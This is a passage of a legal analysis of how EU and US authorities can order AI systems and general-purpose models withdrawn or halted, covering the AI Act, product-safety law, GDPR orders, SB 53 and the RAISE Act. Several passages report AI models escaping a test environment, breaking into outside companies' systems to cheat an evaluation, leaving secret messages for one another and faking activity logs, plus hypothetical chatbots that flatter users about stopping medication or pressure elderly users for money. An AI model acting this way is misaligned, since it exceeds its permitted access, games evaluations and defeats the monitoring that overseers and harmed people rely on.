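A high-risk system can be subject to an order even if it meets the Act's requirements. If an authority finds in an Article 79 evaluation that a compliant system still presents a risk, Article 82 requires it to order the company to remove that risk. The triage tool, for example, might meet every accuracy standard and still endanger patients who have a combination of symptoms that the standards do not cover.

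Article 82 refers to "all appropriate measures" but does not mention withdrawal or recall. If the firm could not make the triage tool safe, ending its use would presumably be the only appropriate measure. Article 82 also does not specify what the authority can do if the firm refuses, so the authority would have to use its general powers.

The Commission evaluates every national measure taken under Article 82, even if no country objects, and can propose a different one. This closer supervision seems reasonable, because the company has followed the rules and an authority is asking it to do more. The Commission must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline, so a company could wait a long time to learn whether the order against it was justified.

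### The general powers of market surveillance

The general market surveillance regulation also applies to AI systems and gives authorities broader powers than Article 79 does. Under its Article 14, they can inspect a company without warning, buy its product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. For AI systems, they can do some of this remotely.

Under Article 16, an authority must act if a product breaches the law or is "liable to compromise the health or safety of users". It must therefore act against a dangerous product even if the product complies with the law. The danger must arise from the product's intended use or from conditions that the company could reasonably foresee. The authority can require measures such as withdrawing the product, recalling it or making it inoperable, which for software amounts to disabling it. If a product is dangerous only for some users, the authority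 can also set conditions for its sale, such as age checks for a chatbot that harms children but not adults.

Article 19 covers serious risks, meaning those that need rapid intervention. The authority must ensure that the product is withdrawn or recalled, if nothing else would remove the risk, or that its sale is prohibited. The authority needs a risk assessment but not the full legal evaluation that Article 79 requires, so Article 19 is probably faster in an emergency. The authority cannot treat a product as a serious risk merely because a safer one exists.

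If a company ignores an order and an authority has no other way to stop a serious risk, Article 14 also lets the authority require a website or app to remove references to the product or show a warning. If that fails, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the website or app. These powers could matter a great deal for a chatbot that runs on servers outside Europe, because the authority can use them without the cooperation of the chatbot's maker.

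When a provider reports a serious incident, the authority must take "appropriate measures" under Article 19 within seven days (Article 73(8) of the AI Act). Article 19 requires a product to come off the market only if the risk is serious, so not every report leads to a ban. A company normally has 10 working days to respond, so an authority that wants to ban a system within the seven days would have to treat the case as urgent and hear the company afterwards. No provider seems to have to report yet, so the deadline has no practical effect for now.

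### A dangerous system that breaks no rule

Suppose a small company uses another firm's model to build a companion chatbot for adults. The chatbot tells users it is an AI, uses no prohibited techniques and has no high-risk purpose. But it tends to agree with users who want to stop taking their psychiatric medication, and several of them end up in hospital.

An authority can evaluate the chatbot under Article 79, which covers any AI system that presents a risk, but it cannot issue an order under that article unless it finds a breach. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to the chatbot. If the authority finds no breach, it therefore cannot use the AI Act's own procedures to take the chatbot off the market.

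Article 16 of the market surveillance regulation seems to fill this gap, because a danger to users' health or safety is enough for authorities to act under it. The company could object that the regulation doesn't apply where more specific rules have the same objective (Article 2(1)), and that the EU's lawmakers limited Article 82 of the AI Act to high-risk systems because they wanted to leave other compliant systems alone. The company could add that the regulation defines "corrective action" as action to end non-compliance (Article 3(16)), and that its chatbot complies.

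The authority seems to have the better argument. Article 16(2) allows it to demand action "to bring the non-compliance to an end or to eliminate the risk", and the second half would be pointless if every order required a breach. Articles 79 and 82 contain no rule about compliant systems that are not high-risk, so arguably no more specific rule overrides Article 16. But an authority that relied on this reading could expect a legal challenge.

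The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, has applied since 13 December 2024 and allows companies to sell only safe products to consumers. Recital 166 of the AI Act describes it as a safety net for AI systems that are not high-risk. Under Article 9(8) of the regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must immediately correct it, including by withdrawing or recalling it where appropriate. If this article covers the chatbot, the company already has a duty to stop, even though the AI Act gives it none.

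It is disputed whether the General Product Safety Regulation covers software that people use on its own. The regulation defines a product as "any item" and does not mention software. *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*, by the law firm MHC, describes an earlier consensus that software counted only as part of a physical product. The European Commission rejected that view in November 2024. Its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) expressly include chatbots and the safety risks of low-risk AI products, and count depression and anxiety as risks to health.

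The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers it questionable to include pure software, given how lawmakers drafted the regulation. Bertuzzi (2024), in *AI sector has another EU law to think about*, warned that resolving the question might take years of legal disputes. The Commission's reading is plausible, because "any item" is broad and Article 6 lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things to consider when judging its safety. But physical products, such as robot vacuum cleaners, can also have those functionalities.

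Several of the regulation's chapters do not apply to products that must meet specific requirements under EU harmonisation law, which sets common rules for selling products. Those chapters include the manufacturer's duty to recall, the national authorities' powers and the Commission's power to ban a seriously dangerous product throughout the EU. The AI Act is probably harmonisation law in this sense, and its rule that people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot is arguably a specific requirement.

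This affects the company more than the authority. If the chatbot is subject to harmonisation law, the company may have no duty under Article 9(8), but the authority can use Article 16 of the market surveillance regulation directly. If it is not, Article 23 of the General Product Safety Regulation applies Article 16 to consumer products. The authority would lack this power only if a court decided both that the chatbot is subject to harmonisation law and that the AI Act's procedures displace Article 16. A court would probably avoid that result, since it would defeat the purpose lawmakers gave in recital 166.

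Product-safety law is much weaker on fundamental rights. Suppose a dating app ranks people of one ethnic group lower than others without breaching the AI Act. This is unlikely to endanger its users' health or safety in the sense of Article 16. Article 19 also covers serious risks to other public interests protected by the applicable law, and a lawyer could argue that these include fundamental rights. If that argument failed, an authority would need another law, such as one on discrimination or data protection.

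Until the high-risk rules apply, a hospital's triage tool is legally in much the same position as the companion chatbot. If the tool endangered patients today, the authority would have to use its general powers or medical device law.

Some of these tools may remain difficult to stop after December 2027. Article 111(2) exempts older systems, and taken literally, this means Article 82 will not cover an unchanged triage tool that a firm first sold in 2026. Tools intended for public hospitals lose the exemption in August 2030. An authority could therefore find it easier to stop a new companion chatbot than an old triage tool in a private hospital.

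### Whether the authorities are ready

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. Spain had already created AESIA, an agency dedicated to supervising AI, in 2023. Italy gave most market surveillance of AI to its National Cybersecurity Agency in September 2025.

It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have a working authority in December 2026. Counting formal designations would probably overstate the number, because an authority can exist in law before it has the staff or technical knowledge to evaluate an AI system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups were still urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

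It is also unclear whether any authority has issued an order under Article 79. Authorities have had little time to do so, because the power is four months old, an evaluation could easily take longer than that, and the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent took effect only on 2 December.

### Halts ordered by data-protection authorities

Data-protection authorities have stopped AI services in Europe without waiting for the AI Act. Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them temporarily or permanently limit or ban the processing of personal data. Italy's authority, the Garante, has used this power against several chatbots.

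The best-known order by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, concerned ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023, a fault exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. On 30 March, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response.

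On 11 April, the Garante listed the changes that OpenAI had to make. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a way to object to training and an age check. The halt had lasted about four weeks, and the model kept running for users in other countries. In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI challenged.

The Garante acted even faster against the Chinese company DeepSeek, asking it for information on 28 January 2025 and ordering it to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 January. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores when the order came. The order did not lead to a quick settlement like the one with OpenAI.

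In an earlier case, closer to the companion chatbot example, the Garante ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend. The regulator issued the order in February 2023 and was concerned about children and emotionally vulnerable people as well as privacy. Regulators can therefore sometimes use data-protection law to stop a dangerous chatbot that would be difficult to reach under Article 79.

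The Garante could move quickly because it did not have to check the chatbots against a product law first. The GDPR also applies to almost every chatbot, whatever its risk category, because almost all of them process personal data. But the Garante must identify a problem with that processing. If a chatbot handled data lawfully but gave dangerous medical advice, the GDPR would provide little basis for stopping it.

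The Garante would also find it harder to repeat its ChatGPT order today. In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national data-protection authority could act against it directly. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, which makes the Irish authority the lead regulator under the GDPR. In an urgent case the Garante could still act alone, but only within Italy and for at most three months (Article 66 of the GDPR).

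## The European Commission's power over models and over systems built on them

When a national authority traces a product's danger to the model it is built on, Article 88 of the EU AI Act leaves action on the model to the European Commission, which works through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the provider for refusing. The AI Office has stronger means of enforcing a halt against the systems it supervises than against the models they are built on.

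### From asking questions to requesting a recall

The Commission will usually start by asking a provider for its documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, as Article 91 allows (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*). The request must set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an inquiry by alerting the AI Office to a suspected risk (Article 90). A company that builds on a model can also prompt one by complaining about the model's provider (Article 89(2)). For example, the software firm with the recruitment tool could report the laboratory for hiding a known limitation of its model.

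The Commission can also evaluate the model under Article 92, either to judge compliance when the provider's answers are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows evaluators access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also require logging to be switched off so that the provider cannot watch what the evaluators are testing.

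Finally, under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider do any of the following:

1. comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
2. reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
3. restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can skip some of these steps. Only the second measure depends on an evaluation, and a "structured dialogue" with the provider (formal talks before a request) is optional.

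The first measure does not cover Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks. The Commission can fine a provider that neglects Article 55. But to make the provider correct the problem under Article 93, the Commission must either evaluate the model first or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

### Whether a provider can refuse

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, according to Article 101(1)(c), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*. The limit is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a provider that withholds information or blocks an evaluation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a limit of 1 percent for those two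 cases, but that figure appears in Article 99(5), which concerns false information about systems, and not in Article 101.

A model provider has a right to respond before the Commission requests a measure and again before it imposes a fine. Article 94 gives the provider the same right to be heard that other companies have before a national authority issues an order, with at least 10 working days to respond unless the case is urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

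If the Commission tells a laboratory on 1 March 2027 that it intends to request a model's withdrawal, the laboratory has until 15 March to respond. The Commission could then make the request on 16 March and give the laboratory a week to comply. If the laboratory refuses, the Commission can send preliminary findings on 24 March and impose a fine on 15 April. The model could keep running throughout this period, which would be longer if the Commission's staff needed time to study the laboratory's replies.

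A written refusal would be good evidence of intention. Intention or negligence would be harder to show if the laboratory had published the model's weights, because a court would probably not blame the laboratory for copies it cannot reach.

A fine also does not switch the model off. If a company ignores a national authority's order about a system, the authority can ban the system under Article 79(5), but Article 93 has no equivalent step for models. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount of a fine, but does not empower the Commission to impose one. A laboratory with an annual turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. If the model earned much more than that, the laboratory might prefer to pay. The Commission could presumably fine it again for continuing to refuse, but only after another round of findings and replies.

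The provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The provider could probably challenge the request too, because refusing it has legal consequences. Under the EU treaties, a measure stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it.

### What the Commission must show before a recall

A restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93(1)(c) is subject only to the general words "where necessary and appropriate", as the European Commission's *Article 93* confirms. Read literally, the article lets the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model or finding a breach. Lawmakers could have set a specific condition for recalls, as they did for the milder mitigation measures in point (b).

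However, a recall has to be necessary for some purpose, and the rest of the paragraph gives only two: making the provider comply and reducing a systemic risk. It would be strange if the Commission needed a full evaluation to ask for a better filter but could ask for the whole model's removal without one. Christoph seems to read the article this way, since he describes recall as the most extreme response to non-compliance or a serious systemic risk.

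A court would probably choose something in between. EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would need evidence of a breach or a serious danger, and a reason to think a milder measure would not work. The Commission could have that evidence without an evaluation under Article 92. For example, if criminals had used the model to shut down several hospitals, it could rely on those attacks.

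### Binding commitments

The provider of a systemic-risk model may be able to avoid a halt by offering, during a structured dialogue, to reduce the risk in another way. For example, a laboratory might promise to keep its model off outside networks until independent experts have tested a new safeguard. The Commission can make such an offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action (Article 93(3)). Christoph compares this procedure to EU competition law, under which a company can settle a case without a finding that it broke the law.

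It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider just for breaking its commitment. Article 101(1) allows fines for infringing the Act and for failing to comply with a measure the Commission requested, but a commitment is something the provider offered. Under Article 6(2) of the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks a commitment. It could also formally request the promised measure and fine the provider for refusing, but this would give the provider more time.

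### Urgent orders

The AI Act has no emergency procedure for models, but Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. These can include preventing a provider from making a model available on the market. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach.

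Interim measures are the closest thing the Commission has to an immediate power to order a model stopped. It cannot use them against a dangerous model whose provider has followed every rule. It can use them only before it opens formal proceedings, and the regulation does not specify how long they last. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the provider for the suspected breach, or make a request under Article 93 alongside the measure.

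A provider could also challenge the power itself. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. The provider could argue that banning a model goes well beyond that, and that only the EU's lawmakers can create such a power, as they did for online platforms in Article 70 of the Digital Services Act. The Commission could reply that it is only bringing forward a restriction that Article 93 already allows. That seems reasonable, but Article 93 allows the Commission to *request* a restriction, while Article 5(3) of the regulation allows it to order one.

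### Models from before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The EU left this rule unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement for these models.

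Until then, the Commission cannot fine a provider because an older model lacks the required documentation. It probably cannot order interim measures either, because those depend on an infringement. It may still be able to request a recall, because Article 93(1)(c) does not mention infringements. The delay matters little for a laboratory that replaces its models every few months, but more for open-weight models from 2024 that other companies still use in their products.

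### Systems under the AI Office's authority

The European Union rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act in July 2026 and added Articles 75a to 75d. The AI Office is now the only body that can enforce the Act against the providers of two groups of systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. The second is AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) gives Facebook, YouTube and Google Search as examples of services whose AI features the AI Office now supervises.

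National authorities keep some systems that would otherwise fall into the first group:

- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2);
- systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, "insofar as" Article 74(6) covers them;
- systems for the administration of justice (Annex III, point 8).

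The third exception probably contains a drafting error. Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, while police and border systems come under Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception would not cover police forces and border authorities, which can't have been the intention.

The AI Office does not supervise ordinary customers. If the laboratory sold its own recruitment tool to the supermarket chain, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory and a national authority would supervise the supermarket chain. The AI Office's authority is exclusive only for obligations under the AI Act, so Italy's Garante could still act against the laboratory's chatbot under data-protection law.

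Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including those in Articles 14(4) and 16(3) of the EU's market surveillance regulation. It can therefore order a company to recall an AI system, and ban the system if the company refuses. It can also enter and seal business premises in the EU, question staff and order a company to preserve data. If the company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. The AI Office can charge the company for the cost of an investigation that finds a breach.

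The AI Office can probably act against a dangerous system that breaks no rule, like the companion chatbot for adults, but the law leaves some doubt. Article 75a refers to Article 16(3) of the market surveillance regulation, which lists possible measures, but not to Article 16(2), which allows an authority to demand the removal of a risk even without a breach. However, Article 14(4) also mentions eliminating risks, and recital 33 of the amending regulation states that the AI Office needs *all* the powers of a national authority.

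If the AI Office finds a breach, it issues a decision under Article 75c, but it must first send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. It can then order the company to comply within a reasonable period and impose the fines in Article 99, which for a prohibited practice can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

The Commission can also add a penalty for each day that the company disobeys. The limit is 5 percent of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", which presumably means 5 percent of an average day's turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. After 220 days, the total would exceed the largest single fine the Commission could impose on the company for refusing to withdraw a model.

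| | General-purpose model | System under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary measure | Request (Article 93) | Order (Articles 75a and 75c) |
| Largest fine for refusing | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| Daily penalty | None | Up to 5 percent of average daily turnover |
| Breaking a binding commitment | Reopened case; no separate fine listed | Fine and daily penalty |

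Before the AI Office bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system in a national market, it must notify that country's market surveillance authority (Article 75(1d)). For an EU-wide ban, it would have to notify the authorities in all 27 countries. They can comment but cannot veto the decision, and the article sets no waiting period. The three-month objection period that follows a national ban does not apply to the AI Office, so its decision could take effect in every country at once.

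The AI Office has had these powers since August 2026 but, like the national authorities, it can for now enforce little beyond the prohibited practices and the transparency rules. Some procedural details are also unfinished. In October, the Commission published draft rules on access to evidence and time limits for fines, and planned to adopt them before the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, broadly supports the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* but asks for better protection of third parties who provide information.

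### Two chatbots built on one model

Suppose the laboratory sells a chatbot, and a small company sells a rival chatbot built on the same model. Both chatbots begin to pressure confused elderly users into handing over their savings. Article 5(1)(b) would probably prohibit this, since it bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age in ways that cause significant harm.

The AI Office can order the laboratory to withdraw its chatbot because the laboratory made both the model and the system. It has no power over the rival's chatbot, which a national market surveillance authority has to deal with under Article 79. That authority can't issue an order under the AI Act against the laboratory's chatbot. It can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

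| Target | Who can stop it under the AI Act | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's chatbot | AI Office | The model and the rival chatbot |
| The rival chatbot | National authority | The model and the laboratory's chatbot |
| The model | Commission, by request or interim order | Only products whose makers can switch to another model |

If only the AI Office acts, users can switch to the rival chatbot, which treats them the same way. If only the national authority acts, the small company loses its product while its much larger competitor keeps selling one with the same fault. The two bodies can share information and coordinate their decisions, but the Act does not require them to act on the same day.

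Withdrawing the model would stop both chatbots at once, along with the harmless products built on it. If the laboratory could correct the fault within a few days, the Commission should probably ask it to do so and leave the two chatbots to the authorities responsible for them. If the laboratory refused, or the fault was dangerous in every product, withdrawing the model would be easier to justify.

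The right response also depends on the source of the fault. If the rival had told its chatbot to keep asking for money, while the laboratory's version behaved well, the national authority could solve the problem alone, and withdrawing the model would be disproportionate. But the authority might first need the AI Office's help to find out where the fault lies.

The rival chatbot's supervisor can also change without any change to its code. The AI Office would take over if a very large online platform built the chatbot into its service, or if the rival retrained the model so extensively that it became the provider of a new general-purpose model. The AI Office would probably also take over if the laboratory bought the rival, although Article 75(1) depends on who "developed" the system, and the two companies were separate when the chatbot was developed.

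### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 requires providers to reply. A "simple request" under Article 75a, which covers systems, does not require a reply.

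*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) but did not name the companies.

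The requests followed a series of security incidents. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. A recent Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

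On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned this power in public in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of their models. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

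As of early December, the only enforcement steps the AI Office is publicly known to have taken against models are requests for information. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. No public account describes a formal evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or an interim order.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these models escaped during tests. That exclusion would not cover a model that was already on the market when it escaped. The Commission can also point to Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its use. But it would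 still have to explain how that duty applies to a model not yet on the market.

### Whether the Commission could act quickly

Christoph ranks the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, emphasises that they apply to providers wherever they are headquartered. On paper this is right. No American authority in the laws compared here has an express power to request a model's recall, and few companies would gladly give up the whole EU market or pay 3 percent of their turnover.

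The main doubt is whether the Commission has enough staff. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person for each of the more than 30 providers answering questions. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In July, the EU added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources (Article 64(3)), but made it subject to the ordinary budget procedure. The same amendment gave the office many more systems to supervise.

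Enforcement of the Digital Services Act also suggests a slow start. That law's main duties took effect for large platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against the social network X within months. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, and it fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. The Commission had a larger team for that law, with years of experience in competition cases.

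Those cases were about punishing companies, but halting a dangerous model could take less time, because the Commission can skip the structured dialogue, shorten the hearing in an emergency and order an interim measure before it opens a case. If the provider cooperates, a telephone call might be enough. It would be harder if the provider disputed the danger. The Commission would then have to persuade a court that a breach was likely, using evidence that mostly belongs to the provider, and 36 people might need weeks to understand a model that the provider's own engineers have studied for months.

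## What authorities and courts in the United States can order

SB 53 gives no authority the power to order a developer to stop a model, and the RAISE Act does not appear to either. State officials receive incident reports and can sue for penalties, but to halt a model they would have to persuade a court to order it under an older, more general law. The federal government has no comparable AI statute, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department order under export-control law led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models worldwide within hours.

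### After an incident report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (§22757.13(c)). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to state whether the model is still running or how the developer has contained the danger.

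The Office must review each report and can pass it to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. But the Legislature gave the Office no power to question the developer, inspect the model or order a halt. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must send the Governor and the Legislature an anonymised summary every year.

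During a proclaimed state of emergency, California's Emergency Services Act lets the Governor commandeer private property (Government Code §8572), which might include a data centre. SB 1047's April 2024 text provided for guidance on AI emergencies, but SB 53 does not, so the Governor's lawyers would have to work out during the crisis what a commandeering order could cover.

From 1 January 2027, developers will have less time to report incidents in New York. They must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one has, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can forward them to the Attorney General. The department could probably use its rulemaking power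 to require more detail in the reports, such as whether a model is still running.

The RAISE Act's sanctions are in §1427, its section on violations. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes them as civil penalties, which can reach $1 million the first time a developer breaks the act and $3 million after that. Neither BillTrack50 nor Davis Wright Tremaine mentions an injunction or an order to halt a model. The department can also fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the ownership statement required before it operates a model in New York. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is unlikely to make a company with revenue above $500 million shut down a model.

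### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. There are four categories:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

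The first three categories of critical safety incident in SB 53 cover only harm that has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the developer does not have to report the theft until someone gets hurt. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen and the police arrest him before he releases it, none of the categories seems to fit. The 24-hour rule has the same weakness because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

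SB 53's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of model weights also counts if it damages property (Labor Code §1107(c)). But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects.

The July break-in at Hugging Face showed how much the fourth category leaves out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each of the category's conditions. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. OpenAI was not trying to make the models deceive it or attack a real company, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. In July it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had used every available means to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because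 the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Later evidence makes the deception easier to prove. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like subverting a developer's monitoring.

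Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The catastrophic-risk condition is still open to argument. SB 53's list of catastrophic behaviour includes evading a developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the potential harm must also meet the act's threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident. A regulator could reasonably think such a disaster more likely after hundreds of agents attacked a company and hid what they were doing. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that almost any improvement in a model's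 abilities increases the possible damage.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must judge how dangerous a model is before it has to report an incident, although officials need such reports to make that same judgement. The Office defends this by saying that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to leave out a stolen laptop, but not the theft of a frontier model's weights, especially since the report can be a few sentences long.

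### Penalties and injunctions

Under §22757.15 of SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue must report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not expressly allow the Attorney General to seek an injunction. It provides for injunctions only when employees sue a developer for violating the whistleblower rules (Labor Code §1107.1(h)). The Attorney General could still seek one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices (Business and Professions Code §17200) and lets courts stop them (§17203). Courts treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, so a developer that breaches SB 53 by breaking its own frontier AI framework arguably violates the Unfair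 Competition Law too. If the framework promised that two outside laboratories would confirm a model's safeguards before its release, a judge could order the developer to keep that promise. A judge could also order the start-up to file its report.

The Attorney General seems to have a better, though untested, argument than the developer, who could reply that the Legislature left out SB 1047's injunction clause on purpose. Section 5(c) of SB 53 states that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and §22757.15(b) reserves only the civil penalties for the Attorney General. If the developer had followed its framework and every other specific rule, the Attorney General would have to show that offering the model was "unfair", a much vaguer standard than breach of a specific rule.

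So far, attorneys general have mostly used general law to investigate AI companies. In January 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI over sexualised images of women and children that its chatbot Grok had allegedly generated. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that he urged the company "to take immediate action". An order to do so would have to come from a court.

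Bonta is also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He may have an additional legal basis in this case, because OpenAI signed a binding agreement with his office when it restructured in 2025. The agreement commits OpenAI to security measures, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. If OpenAI broke those commitments, Bonta could presumably ask a court to enforce them without relying on SB 53.

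Some states without a frontier AI law have also acted. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. Alabama is relying on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to State AG Report's *Alabama AG Marshall Launches Investigation into OpenAI Data Breach*.

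Deception law fits cases in which a company has exaggerated its safeguards to customers. It fits the Hugging Face hack less well, because the victim was another company and one of the models was not yet on sale. Even if Alabama won, a court might order OpenAI to correct its statements without ordering it to stop the models.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to a Claims Journal report that month, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

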